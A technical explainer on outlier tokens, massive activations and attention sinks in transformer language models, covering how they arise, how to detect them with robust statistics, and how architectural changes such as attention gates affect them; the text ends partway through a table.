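# Outlier tokens and extreme activations in interpretability research: finding them, and what excluding, clipping or reweighting them changes

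## What outlier tokens and extreme activations are

An outlier token is a position in a text where a language model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, are far larger than at other positions. Most large language models have at least one such position, usually the very first. The activations at a position form a vector, and in an outlier token one or two entries typically account for nearly all of the vector's length. Researchers call these entries massive activations. Outlier tokens and massive activations matter to interpretability research, the study of how a model's internal computation leads to its output, because researchers usually start by collecting activations and then average, compare or compress them. A single vector a thousand times longer than the others can determine the result.

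### How a transformer processes text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It then looks up a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) for each token. Many papers on this subject use LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters, whose vectors have 4,096 entries each. Many models also place a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before the text, and it has a vector like any other token.

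The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in LLaMA2-7B. Each layer has an attention block, which carries information from one position to another, and a feed-forward block (or MLP), which works on each position separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give the step that every block performs in the common design. In words it comes to this:

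new vector = old vector + block(RMSNorm(old vector))

Each transformer block adds its output to the vector at each token position instead of overwriting it. This running sum is called the residual stream. A very large number that an early block adds therefore stays in the stream until a later block adds the negative of that number.

RMSNorm (root mean square normalization) divides a vector by its norm (its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and multiplies it by the square root of the number of entries. The normalized vectors therefore all have the same length, 64 in LLaMA2-7B, and differ only in direction. The model then usually multiplies each entry by a learned scale before the vector enters the block. Older models such as BERT and GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the entries.

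An ordinary token with 4,096 entries of size 0.2 has a norm of 12.8, and RMSNorm turns each entry into 1. If one entry is 2,600 instead, the norm rises to about 2,600. RMSNorm then turns that entry into 64 and the other 4,095 into about 0.005, so the block receives a vector with practically one non-zero entry.

An attention block consists of several parallel heads. For each token, a head computes three short vectors: a query, a key and a value. A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so every token can attend to the first one, which can attend only to itself. The head scores each of these tokens by multiplying the current token's query with that token's key, entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing by a constant that depends on the size of the head. The softmax function turns the scores into weights by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing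 each result by their total, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. The head's output is the weighted average of the value vectors. Softmax also exaggerates differences between scores. If one token scores 5 and a hundred others score 0, the one token gets 60 per cent of the weight.

### Rows, columns and cells

The residual-stream vectors of one text at one layer can be stacked into a table with one row per token and one column per dimension. The numbers in this small example are invented, but their scale is close to that of activations in LLaMA2-7B.

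| Token | Dimension A | Dimension B | Dimension C | Dimension D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (first token) | 0.3 | 2,600 | −0.1 | 8.4 |
| rain | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 7.9 |
| fell | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 9.2 |
| overnight | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 8.1 |

The value 2,600 is a massive activation, an extreme cell. It also makes the first token an outlier token, an extreme row, because the row's norm is computed from a sum of squares, and the square of 2,600 dominates that sum. Dimension D is an outlier dimension, an extreme column, because all its values are large, though none is extreme on its own.

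Dimension B is harder to classify. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) define a massive activation as a single number that depends on both the token and the dimension, whereas an outlier dimension is a whole column with large values at many tokens. Using an existing definition of outlier dimensions, they found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which held a massive activation. So a column like B looks ordinary at nearly every token, and a researcher who searches for columns that are large throughout a text will miss it. Many papers use "outlier dimension" more loosely, in a sense that includes B because its maximum is far above that of any other column.

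Extreme rows and extreme columns can also occur separately. Sun and colleagues found one dimension with uniformly large values at every image patch, and no outlier tokens, in a masked autoencoder. The distinction is not always this clear. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports massive activations in every token's vector in the Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 model families, a pattern that Sun and colleagues would describe as an extreme column.

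Papers use different terms for these. "Spike token" and "high-norm token" mean an outlier token. "Spike channel", "rogue dimension" and "outlier feature" refer to columns, but in work on sparse autoencoders "feature" means a learned direction.

### How large they are

Sun and colleagues compared the largest entry in several models with the median entry at the same layer. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, later ran 5,000 texts through 24 newer models from eight families. They took the median from only the token with the largest entry, so their ratios are only roughly comparable with those of Sun and colleagues.

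| Model | Largest entry | Median entry | Approximate ratio | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 0.4 | 3,000 | Sun and colleagues |
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 0.2 | 13,000 | Sun and colleagues |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 0.3 | 24,000 | Sun and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.4 | 280 | Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.1 | 5,600 | Chen and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.9 | 7,200 | Chen and colleagues |
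| Gemma3-27B-it | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,000 | Chen and colleagues |

Small and old models have extreme activations too. Entries in GPT-2, from 2019, reach about 3,000 at the first position. Within a family, larger models mostly have larger peaks, but the differences between families are much bigger. Qwen3.5 stays in the hundreds to low thousands, while Gemma 3 reaches the hundreds of thousands. Architecture can also affect the size of the peak. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) gives a largest entry of 17,536 for Pythia-410M, at the first token, and of 378 for a version with an added gate on the attention output. Even so, 20 of the 24 models that Chen and colleagues tested contain at least one entry that meets Sun and colleagues' definition of a massive activation.

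Ratios between whole vectors are smaller than ratios between single entries, because the thousands of small entries in an ordinary vector add up. In the RMSNorm example above, the extreme entry is 13,000 times its neighbours, but the norm is only about 200 times the ordinary norm. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tracks the norm of the BOS token through six models and reports jumps by factors of 1,000 to 10,000 in the early layers. Its figures for LLaMA3 8B are less consistent. The paper gives the BOS norm as about 100 times that of other tokens in one place and about 1,000 times in another. In the middle layers, the norm of an outlier token is roughly hundreds to thousands of times the ordinary norm, and the gap usually closes in the last layers.

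Outlier tokens usually occur at the first position. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) shows high-norm tokens in every model it plots from the LLaMA2, LLaMA3.1, LLaMA3.2, Phi3 and Qwen2 series, especially at the start of the text. It hardly matters which token comes first. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each token in the vocabulary at the first position in seven models, and over 98 per cent of them developed massive activations there. The same tokens rarely did so later in a text.

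Some models have further outlier tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, these include the first full stop or line break. In Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, they include other punctuation and words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" or "of". Whether massive activations appear can also depend on the BOS token. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), Gemma-7B and the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 show massive activations on a test sentence only when the BOS token precedes it.

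### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from later tokens regardless of its meaning. *ValueDiff* (2026) reports that later positions give the BOS token 41 per cent of their attention on average in Qwen3-4B, and 20 per cent in Gemma3-4B. In a text of a thousand tokens, an even split would give each token less than one per cent.

Sinks usually fall on the outlier tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations first appear in the output of layer 2, and from layer 3 onward most of the attention goes to the two tokens that carry them. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) describes massive activations as the usual explanation for sinks. But the two are separate properties, since massive activations concern the size of a vector and sinks concern attention weights. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* includes a model trained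 with a different arrangement of normalization. Its largest entry was 92, compared with 3,818 in the standard model, but its sink ratio, a measure of how widespread sinks are, was 42 per cent, compared with 46 per cent in the standard model. Finding a sink in a standard model is therefore good but not conclusive evidence of an outlier token.

### A short history

Researchers first noticed outliers in particular columns, or dimensions, of the activations. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an earlier type of transformer that fills in missing words, and found that its performance depended heavily on a handful of dimensions. In the base version these were numbers 308 and 381 out of 768, where up to 95 per cent of tokens had abnormally large values. In the same year William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel showed that a few "rogue dimensions" in models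 such as GPT-2 dominate the standard measures of similarity between vectors. Engineers then ran into the problem in quantization, which saves memory by storing numbers at lower precision. One huge value stretches the scale so far that ordinary values round to almost nothing. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) counted 150,000 outlier values per text in models with 6.7 billion parameters, all in six columns, and kept those columns at higher precision.

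Researchers came to outlier rows by studying attention. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) wanted chatbots to handle endless conversations while storing only the most recent tokens. Llama-2-13B broke down as soon as the first tokens left its memory. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5,158 with the latest 1,024 tokens and 5.40 with the first four tokens plus the latest 1,020. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks worked nearly as well, so position mattered more than content. Xiao and colleagues named these tokens attention sinks and attributed them to softmax. Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to one, so the head must put weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. A year later, Sun and colleagues linked the sinks to extreme values, which they named massive activations, in individual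 cells of the activation table.

### What one row does to a calculation

Suppose a text has 512 tokens, and the first token's vector has a norm of 1,000 while the other 511 have a norm of 1. The first token alone contributes a vector of length about 2 to the average, twice the length of any ordinary vector. Its effect on measures based on squares is even larger, because it contributes 1,000,000 to the table's sum of squares and the other tokens together contribute 511. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a single direction accounts for at least *c*/(*c* + 1) of the table's sum of squares, where *c* is the squared norm of the large row divided by the summed squared norms of all other rows. In this example, that is 99.95 per cent. An estimate of how many directions the model uses at this layer would therefore be one, because of the first token.

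Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues showed that growth in the first token's activation is enough to make the activations in the middle layers seem to collapse into very few directions. When they prevented that growth in LLaMA3 8B, most of the collapse went away. Several groups had noticed the collapse earlier, and some had explained it as the model discarding irrelevant information.

Outlier dimensions distort cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) in a comparable way. If two vectors each have 767 entries of size 1 with unrelated signs, their similarity is close to 0. Adding one dimension in which both have the value 100 raises it to about 0.93.

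Researchers have good reason to treat extreme values separately, but the result depends on how they do it. Suppose that in the 512-token example the vectors have 4,096 entries and point in unrelated directions. If the researcher changes nothing, the largest direction accounts for 99.95 per cent of the sum of squares. Clipping the first token's norm to 10 reduces this share to 16 per cent, and excluding the token reduces it to less than 1 per cent. All three calculations are correct, but the first describes the whole table, the last describes only ordinary tokens, and the middle one depends on the limit the researcher chose.

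## Finding the outliers in a given model

Models differ in which tokens are outliers, how large the outliers are and at which layers they occur, so researchers have to measure them before deciding how to treat them. The procedure is to plot the norm of every token by position and layer, list the largest activations at each layer, measure how much attention the suspected tokens receive, and then fix a rule that separates outlier tokens from ordinary ones. Sun and colleagues used 100 texts of 4,096 tokens each to locate massive activations, but a few texts are enough for a first look because the extreme values vary little between texts. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation averaged 2,557 over those 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141.

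### Plotting norms by position and layer

The norms should be measured in the residual stream after each layer has added its output and before RMSNorm, which removes the difference in length. Keys and values are even less suitable because the difference there is reversed. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that the first token's residual vector in LLaMA3-8B is far longer than the others from about layer 2 onward, while its keys and values are much shorter than average. Numerical precision also matters, because the 16-bit format float16 only holds numbers up to about 65,500. Larger entries in Gemma 3 become infinities, so *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* uses 32-bit precision for that model.

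In most models the plot rises suddenly in an early layer, stays high for many layers and falls suddenly near the end. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call the blocks that add the extreme values step-up blocks and those that cancel them step-down blocks. They count attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so blocks 3 and 4 together make up layer 2. The last column of the table converts their block numbers into layers.

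| Model | Layers | Step-up blocks | Step-down blocks | Layer outputs with extreme values at full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32 | 4 | 62 | 2–30 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 40 | 8 | 78, 79 | 4–38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 | 5–26 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 | 5–44 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 14 | 70, 72 | 7–34 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 14 | 79 | 7–39 |

In LLaMA3-8B the extreme values last until block 64, the final one. Qwen3-8B has massive activations to remove at layer 20 but not at layer 4. The table counts layers from 1, but many papers and programs count from 0. For example, *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) places the rise in LLaMA-2 at layer 1, which is layer 2 in the table.

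The plot has a different shape in other models. In Phi-2 and OPT, the extreme values build up gradually over many layers. In Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma 3 models, they keep growing with depth, and Gemma-7B has a spike at the last layer. The plot should therefore show every layer separately rather than an average over layers. In the ungated Pythia-410M model that *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* examines, the largest entry averaged over layers is 320 at the end of training, compared with a peak of 17,536 at layer 8.

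### Listing the largest entries

The next step is to sort the entries at each layer by absolute value and note the token and dimension of each. At one layer of LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found that the five largest entries were 2,622, 1,547, 802, 477 and 157. The tenth largest was 46 and the median 0.2. They count an entry as a massive activation if it meets two conditions, where |*h*| stands for the absolute values of all entries at that layer:

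entry > 100, and entry ≥ about 1,000 × median(|*h*|)

Four entries in LLaMA2-7B clearly meet Sun and colleagues' definition, which they call loose. These entries lie in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The fifth-largest entry is above 100 but only about 785 times the median, and Sun and colleagues do not count it. The cutoff is obvious in LLaMA2-13B, where the second-largest entry is 781 and the third is 51. It is arbitrary in Mixtral-8x7B, where the median is 0.3 and the threshold is therefore 300, because the entries decline gradually past that value, from 303 for the fifth-largest to 183 for the tenth.

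The condition on the median can also mislead when a researcher compares two versions of a model. *A Refined Analysis* compares a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model with and without an added component meant to remove massive activations. The component raised the largest entry slightly, from 1,416 to 1,512, but it also raised the median from 0.8 to 3.1. The ratio therefore fell from 1,770 to 488, so the model with the component has no massive activations if the criterion is applied strictly. The paper sensibly lists the component as a failure. It is safer to report the largest entry and the median as well as whether the model meets the criterion.

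### Measuring attention sinks

Gu and colleagues turned the visual impression of a sink into a number. For one head and a text of *T* tokens, let *A*(*i*, *k*) be the share of attention that token *i* gives to token *k*. The sink score of token *k* is the average over all tokens that can attend to it:

score(*k*) = [*A*(*k*, *k*) + *A*(*k* + 1, *k*) + … + *A*(*T*, *k*)] / (*T* − *k* + 1)

The sink rate of the model is the fraction of heads, across all layers, in which the first token's score exceeds a threshold:

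sink rate = (number of heads with score(1) > 0.3) / (number of heads)

With texts of 64 tokens, the sink rate is 77 per cent in GPT2-XL, 92 per cent in LLaMA2-7B and 99 per cent in LLaMA3-8B. Gu and colleagues say there is no principled way to find the best threshold. They chose 0.3 because it is strict and makes the results depend less on text length.

The text length still has to be the same in every comparison. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) measured the average share of attention that later tokens give to the first one. In a small standard model, this share fell from 32 per cent at 96 tokens to 13 per cent at 768. But an even split would also give each token less in a longer text, and the first token's share rose from about 30 times an even share to about 97 times.

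Papers also define the rate differently. Sun, Canziani and colleagues count a head if any token in the first half of the text exceeds the threshold, so their "sink ratio" includes sinks at full stops. Gu and colleagues' rate excludes these because it covers only the first token.

Some recent models need a different measure. In gpt-oss, an OpenAI model, layers that attend to the whole text alternate with layers that attend only to a window of recent tokens. Once the first token has left the window, its attention share in the windowed layers must be zero. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) therefore scores gpt-oss only at the layers with full attention. Qwen3.6-27B has full attention in 16 of its 64 layers, and its sinks appear at some layers and not at others, which a single average over all layers would hide. Yang and Song tested 50 texts of 256 tokens and required at least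 half of the heads at a layer to have a sink. Eleven texts met this condition at layer 15, none at layer 19, eleven at layer 47 and none at layer 51.

The norm plot is still needed even when a token receives high attention. In a Qwen3 model, Yang and Song found that attention sinks formed at layer 3 for 10 texts and at layer 7 for 40, although activation size jumped at layer 6 for both groups. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* reports that in LLaMA-3.2-1B, the first token's score in the block after the jump is 0.89. Removing the massive activations lowers the score to about 0.46, still well above 0.3.

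### Fixing a rule

A common way to find outliers is the three-sigma rule, which flags any value more than three standard deviations above the mean. It works badly here because the outliers themselves raise the mean and standard deviation, and therefore the threshold they have to exceed, an effect statisticians call masking.

The extreme case is easy to work out. Suppose a text has *n* tokens, one with norm *M* and the rest with norm 0. (Adding the same amount to every norm would change nothing.) The mean is *M*/*n* and the standard deviation is *M*/√*n*. The outlier's z-score, its distance from the mean in standard deviations, is then

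(*M* − *M*/*n*) / (*M*/√*n*) = (*n* − 1)/√*n*

*M* cancels out, so the score does not depend on how large the outlier is. No other arrangement of *n* values gives a higher score. For 10 tokens the limit is 2.85, so a three-sigma rule can never flag anything. For 11 tokens it is 3.02, just above the threshold. Some software divides by *n* instead of *n* − 1 when computing the variance, which raises the limit for 10 tokens to exactly 3, still not above the threshold.

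Longer texts remove this limit, but the rule can still miss outliers in them. For example, a text might have 512 tokens, where the first has norm 1,000, a full stop has norm 100 and the rest have norm 1. The mean is then about 3 and the standard deviation about 44, so the threshold is about 136. The rule flags the first token but misses the full stop, even though its norm is 100 times that of an ordinary token. If a tenth or more of the tokens are outliers of equal size, the rule flags none of them, however long the text is.

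The median avoids masking, because it depends on the middle of the sorted values and hardly moves when a few values become huge. The matching measure of spread is the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the values from their median. The robust version of the z-score is

(norm − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

where the constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation for normally distributed data. Suppose ten tokens have norms of 11, 11, 12, 12, 12, 13, 13, 13, 14 and 2,600. The mean is 271 and the standard deviation 818, so the three-sigma threshold is about 2,726 and the outlier escapes. The median is 12.5 and the MAD 0.5, which gives the outlier a robust score of about 3,500. The token with norm 14 scores 2.

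The MAD has a drawback of its own for this purpose. If ordinary norms at a layer lie close together, say at 100 with a MAD of 2, a cut-off of three flags a token with norm 110, which nobody would call an outlier token. A multiple of the median norm is closer to what researchers mean by the term:

token *t* is an outlier if norm(*t*) > *c* × median norm at that layer

Some sparse autoencoder training code filters tokens with a rule of this kind. A reasonable starting value is *c* = 10, which selects both the first token and the full stop in the 512-token example. If the norm plot has a wide gap between ordinary tokens and outliers, the exact value doesn't matter, because every *c* inside the gap selects the same tokens. Without such a gap, the researcher should try several values and see whether the result changes.

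Even the median fails once more than half the values are outliers. This can happen within a single text, such as one with repeated tokens, so the median should come from a large sample of ordinary texts.

### Why dropping the first position is not enough

Many researchers skip these steps and just leave out position 0. This removes every outlier token in some models, such as LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, where Sun and colleagues found massive activations only at the first token. But leaving out position 0 misses the full stop or line break in LLaMA2-7B, and the punctuation and minor words in Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. LLaMA2-70B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2 have the same kinds of outliers as the Mistral models, and in LLaMA2-70B numerals, for example in dates, can also be outliers. *A Refined Analysis* also reports massive activations at words that no list of delimiters would include, such as "polished",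 "mass" and "cold", in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B. In vision transformers, the position of the outliers varies from image to image.

*House of Cards* (2024) compares a short text about summer and winter with and without a BOS token in LLaMA2-7B. Without the token, the first word, "Summer", and the first full stop have massive activations. Adding it at the start removes them from "Summer" but not from the full stop.

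Researchers can't assume that every BOS token is an outlier. When *House of Cards* places the BOS token in the middle or at the end of the text, after the first full stop, it does not develop massive activations. Developers often prepare training data by joining documents end to end and cutting the result into pieces of equal length. A BOS token in the middle of a piece may then be ordinary, while the first token of the piece, which can be any word, is an outlier. Some models have no BOS token, and their outlier is usually the first word of the text.

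Repeated tokens can also become outliers. Yona and colleagues gave LLaMA-2 long runs of the same word and found that the token's norm grows with the number of repetitions until it is close to that of the BOS token. They report similar patterns in LLaMA-1, LLaMA-3 and Mistral. The cause is in the first attention layer, where the first token of a text can attend only to itself, so a head returns that token's own value vector. Late in a long run of identical tokens, a head averages nearly identical value vectors, so it also returns almost exactly the token's own value vector. Yona and colleagues proved that, as the run gets longer, the vector of the last repeated token approaches that of the same token alone. Real data can contain such runs, for example in dividing lines made of one symbol or in blocks of blank lines.

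The usual measures fail to detect outliers when the whole text is one repeated token. Gu and colleagues found a sink rate of zero for such texts in Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B, compared with 75 to 91 per cent for random tokens. The rate was zero because all positions had identical vectors with massive activations, so attention spread evenly over them. Comparing each norm with the median would also fail, because the median would itself be the norm of an outlier.

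Chat models add special tokens that mark the beginning and end of each turn. Some of these could be outliers too, since they resemble delimiters. Gu and colleagues found similar sink rates in the base and chat versions of LLaMA2-7B (92.5 and 92.9 per cent), but these rates cover only the first token. It therefore helps to plot a chat model's norms on text in the chat format, which includes the turn markers.

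The first position also causes trouble for researchers who want the activation of a token *t* without any context. If they feed the model *t* alone, written [*t*], the token is at position 0 and its vector carries little information about its meaning. They can instead feed [BOS, *t*] and read the second position. In a comparison on 50 texts of 1,024 tokens, with GPT-2 and Gemma models, vectors from [BOS, *t*] had a much higher cosine similarity to the vectors of the same tokens in running text than vectors from [*t*] did. Putting a random token before *t* also gave a closer match than [*t*], and so did BOS followed by one fixed token unrelated to *t*.

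### Which architectures have fewer outliers

Several changes to the standard design reduce sinks, massive activations or both. Sun, Canziani and colleagues made the most direct comparison by training a series of seven-billion-parameter models that differ in one respect at a time.

| Change to the standard model | Sink ratio | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Separate gate for each channel of the attention output | 4.5% | 202 |
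| Separate gate for each head | 6.4% | 186 |
| One gate shared by all heads | 31.2% | 316 |
| Gates that do not depend on the input | 41–44% | 1,797–1,922 |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 44.7% | 520 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 61.0% | 153 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

A gate multiplies the attention output by a number, which in the first three gated models depends on the token's current vector. This lets a head contribute almost nothing without putting its attention on a sink. DynamicTanh limits each entry separately instead of rescaling the whole vector. All these models predict text about equally well. Only input-dependent gates with a separate gate for each head or channel nearly eliminate both sinks and massive activations. The two normalization changes shrink the largest entries but leave the sinks in place. Training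 only on late positions reduces the sinks but not the largest entries.

Larger gated models show the same pattern. Rizwan and colleagues quote results for a 15-billion-parameter model in which giving each head its own gate reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to about 94. A gate shared across heads also reduced the activations but left 30.1 per cent of attention on the first token.

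Their own measurements, from September 2026, are less clear. They trained four models of about one million parameters, each with three random seeds.

| Model | Attention on the first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 32% | 74.9 |
| With a gate | 26% | 36.2 |
| Mostly linear attention, some gated | 18% | 97.9 |
| The same with attention residuals | 20% | 38.9 |

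Linear attention replaces the growing store of keys and values with a fixed-size memory, and attention residuals replace the running sum of the residual stream with a learned weighting of earlier outputs. The gate halved the largest activation, but its effect on sinks is inconclusive because the sink measurements for the three standard models alone ranged from 9 to 46 per cent. Rizwan and colleagues note that their gates were still mostly open after 1,500 training steps, with an average value of 0.69, compared with 0.12 in the large model. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well gates work after full training. Attention residuals reduced the activations but not the sinks.

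Learned sink terms, which give each head a place to put attention other than a real token, have had mixed results. Sun and colleagues added a learned key and value to every head of GPT-2, and the massive activations disappeared. *A Refined Analysis* confirms a large reduction in GPT-2, but the same change failed in the one-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The heads in gpt-oss have a learned term in the softmax, and its 20-billion-parameter version still has massive activations. Gu and colleagues found no sinks in models of up to one billion parameters that replace softmax with a sigmoid, which does not force the attention weights to add up to one.

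You therefore can't reliably tell from a model's description whether it has outliers. Normalizing the output of each block reduced the largest entry in the experiment by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, but Gemma 3 does this and its largest entries are still in the hundreds of thousands. *A Refined Analysis* found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B, although the earlier OLMo-7B has them. Kimi K3 combines gates, linear attention and attention residuals, but its technical report includes only benchmark scores, with no measurements of sinks or activation size.

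## How a model produces extreme activations, and why

In most models that researchers have examined closely, one or two blocks near the start of the network write the massive activations into the residual stream. RMSNorm then turns the token carrying them into almost the same vector in every text, and many attention heads attend to that token by default, making it an attention sink. Researchers largely agree on this sequence but disagree about what triggers the first block and why models learn attention sinks at all.

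### How one block amplifies one direction

Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked out how the feed-forward block of layer 2 produces the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B. That block has about 11,000 hidden units. Each unit takes the dot product of the incoming vector *h* with two learned weight vectors, which gives two numbers, *a* and *b*. The unit then applies the SiLU function to *a* and multiplies the result by *b*. Every output coordinate of the block is a weighted sum of these products.

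SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into almost zero. For the outlier tokens in this block, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that it changes the numbers very little. If it changed nothing, each unit would produce *a* × *b*. Both numbers grow in proportion to *h*, so their product grows with the square. Each output coordinate is then a quadratic form:

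output = *h*ᵀ*S* *h* = λ₁(*s*₁ · *h*)² + λ₂(*s*₂ · *h*)² + …

Here *S* is a symmetric table of numbers that depends only on the block's weights, with a different table for each output coordinate. The vectors *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions of length one. The eigenvalues λ measure how strongly the output responds to each direction. For most output coordinates no eigenvalue stands out. For the coordinates that carry massive activations, one eigenvalue is orders of magnitude larger than the others, which leaves

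output ≈ λ(*s* · *h*)²

RMSNorm has already set the length of *h* to 64, so only its direction matters, and (*s* · *h*)² equals 4,096 times the squared cosine of the angle between *s* and *h*. An unrelated vector in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with *s*, which gives an output of about λ. A vector with a cosine of 0.9, about 58 times as large, gives about 3,300λ.

The extreme coordinates all have nearly the same direction *s*, so they become extreme at the same few tokens and in nearly fixed proportions that depend on their eigenvalues.

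The first token attends only to itself, so the attention block multiplies its vector by the same matrix in every text. In the trained model, this multiplication turns the vector towards *s*. The few vocabulary items for which this doesn't happen are mostly rare characters whose embeddings hardly changed during training. Full stops and line breaks have embeddings nearly parallel to the learned scale in RMSNorm, which makes them unusually long after normalization. In several early heads they then attend mostly to themselves, which has an effect close to being the first token. Long runs of one repeated word have a similar effect, as described in the previous section.

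After the step-up block, the middle blocks add values to these coordinates that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations, so the activations hardly change from layer to layer. The step-down blocks near the end have the same kind of dominant eigenvalue, but their output has the opposite sign and cancels the massive activations. However, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that massive activations reappear at the first token in the last two layers, but do not explain why.

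This type of feed-forward block amplifies values efficiently, but models develop extreme values without it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models with other designs. The largest entry was 3,818 in the standard model, 3,369 with an older feed-forward block that has no separate gate, 688 with a purely linear block, and 637 with attention layers in place of all feed-forward blocks. The last two models built up their extreme values over many layers instead of in one step.

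### From a huge entry to a constant key

Suppose an outlier token has one coordinate of 3,000, and its remaining coordinates together have a norm of 100. The norm of the whole vector is

√(3,000² + 100²) ≈ 3,002

and the remaining coordinates make up 100/3,002, or about 3 per cent, of that length. After RMSNorm in a model with 4,096 dimensions, the large coordinate is just under 64 and all the others together have a length of 2.1. Now take a second outlier token with the same large coordinate, whose remaining coordinates point in a perpendicular direction. Without the large coordinate, the cosine similarity of the two tokens would be 0. With it, the similarity is 3,000²/(3,000² + 100²), or 0.999. Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured the same convergence in LLaMA2-7B, where outlier tokens differ before the step-up block and have similarities close to 1 after it.

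The other coordinates still carry their information at its original size in the residual stream, but RMSNorm makes each block's input from them about 30 times smaller than it would be without the large coordinate. Once a step-down block cancels the large coordinate, RMSNorm no longer shrinks the others.

A head computes a token's key by multiplying the token's normalized vector by a weight matrix with one row per coordinate. If one coordinate is 64 and the others are close to 0, the key is about 64 times that coordinate's row, whatever the text. If two or three coordinates are extreme and in fixed proportions, the key is a fixed mixture of their rows. Because this key hardly ever changes, the queries of other tokens can adapt to it during training. In heads with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, while in heads without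 a sink they are about equally far from both.

Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key in LLaMA3-8B attracts attention through its direction. The key is short, which by itself would lower its attention scores, but its small angle to the queries more than makes up for this. The token's value vector is also short, so a head that puts nearly all its weight on this token adds very little to the residual stream.

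If sinks depend on keeping one key apart from all the others, heads with fewer dimensions should have fewer sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed this, measuring a sink ratio of 4 per cent with 8 dimensions per head, 28 per cent with 32 and 46 per cent with the usual 128. The smallest heads also made the model worse, but the ratio was still only 11 per cent when 512 small heads replaced 32 large ones, which kept the total number of dimensions the same.

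### What triggers the amplifier

Three papers from 2026 identify different triggers for massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (March) attributes them to the shared direction *s*. Shi and colleagues (May) attribute them to one "massive emergence layer" in which RMSNorm and the feed-forward block work together. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (October) traces them to a single coordinate of the feed-forward block's input.

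Shi and colleagues mainly studied Qwen3-4B, where the jump occurs in layer 7. At that layer, the first token's largest coordinates coincide with the largest learned scales in RMSNorm, so its normalized vector is much longer than those of other tokens. (The examples above show equal lengths because they leave out the learned scales.) The feed-forward block then amplifies the vector further. When Shi and colleagues removed that block, the first token still developed raised values in the middle layers, but they faded with depth. When they instead removed the RMSNorm step before it, massive activations appeared and lasted but were much smaller. The feed-forward block is therefore the main source of massive activations, and RMSNorm mostly affects their size.

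The claim that a single layer is responsible is only approximately true. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* lists two step-up blocks in different layers for Qwen2.5-7B. The papers also report different layers for the Llama 3.1 family. Shi and colleagues place the emergence layer of Llama3.1-8B at layer 6, but the October paper finds the jump at layer 2 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which is built on Llama3.1-8B.

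The October paper makes a more serious objection to the March account. The quadratic form requires SiLU to leave its input almost unchanged, so the October paper compared the vectors before and after SiLU at the first token of random texts. If SiLU changed nothing, their cosine similarity and the ratio of their lengths would both be 1.

| Model | Layer of the jump | Gating channel | Cosine similarity | Ratio of lengths |
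|---|---|---|---|---|
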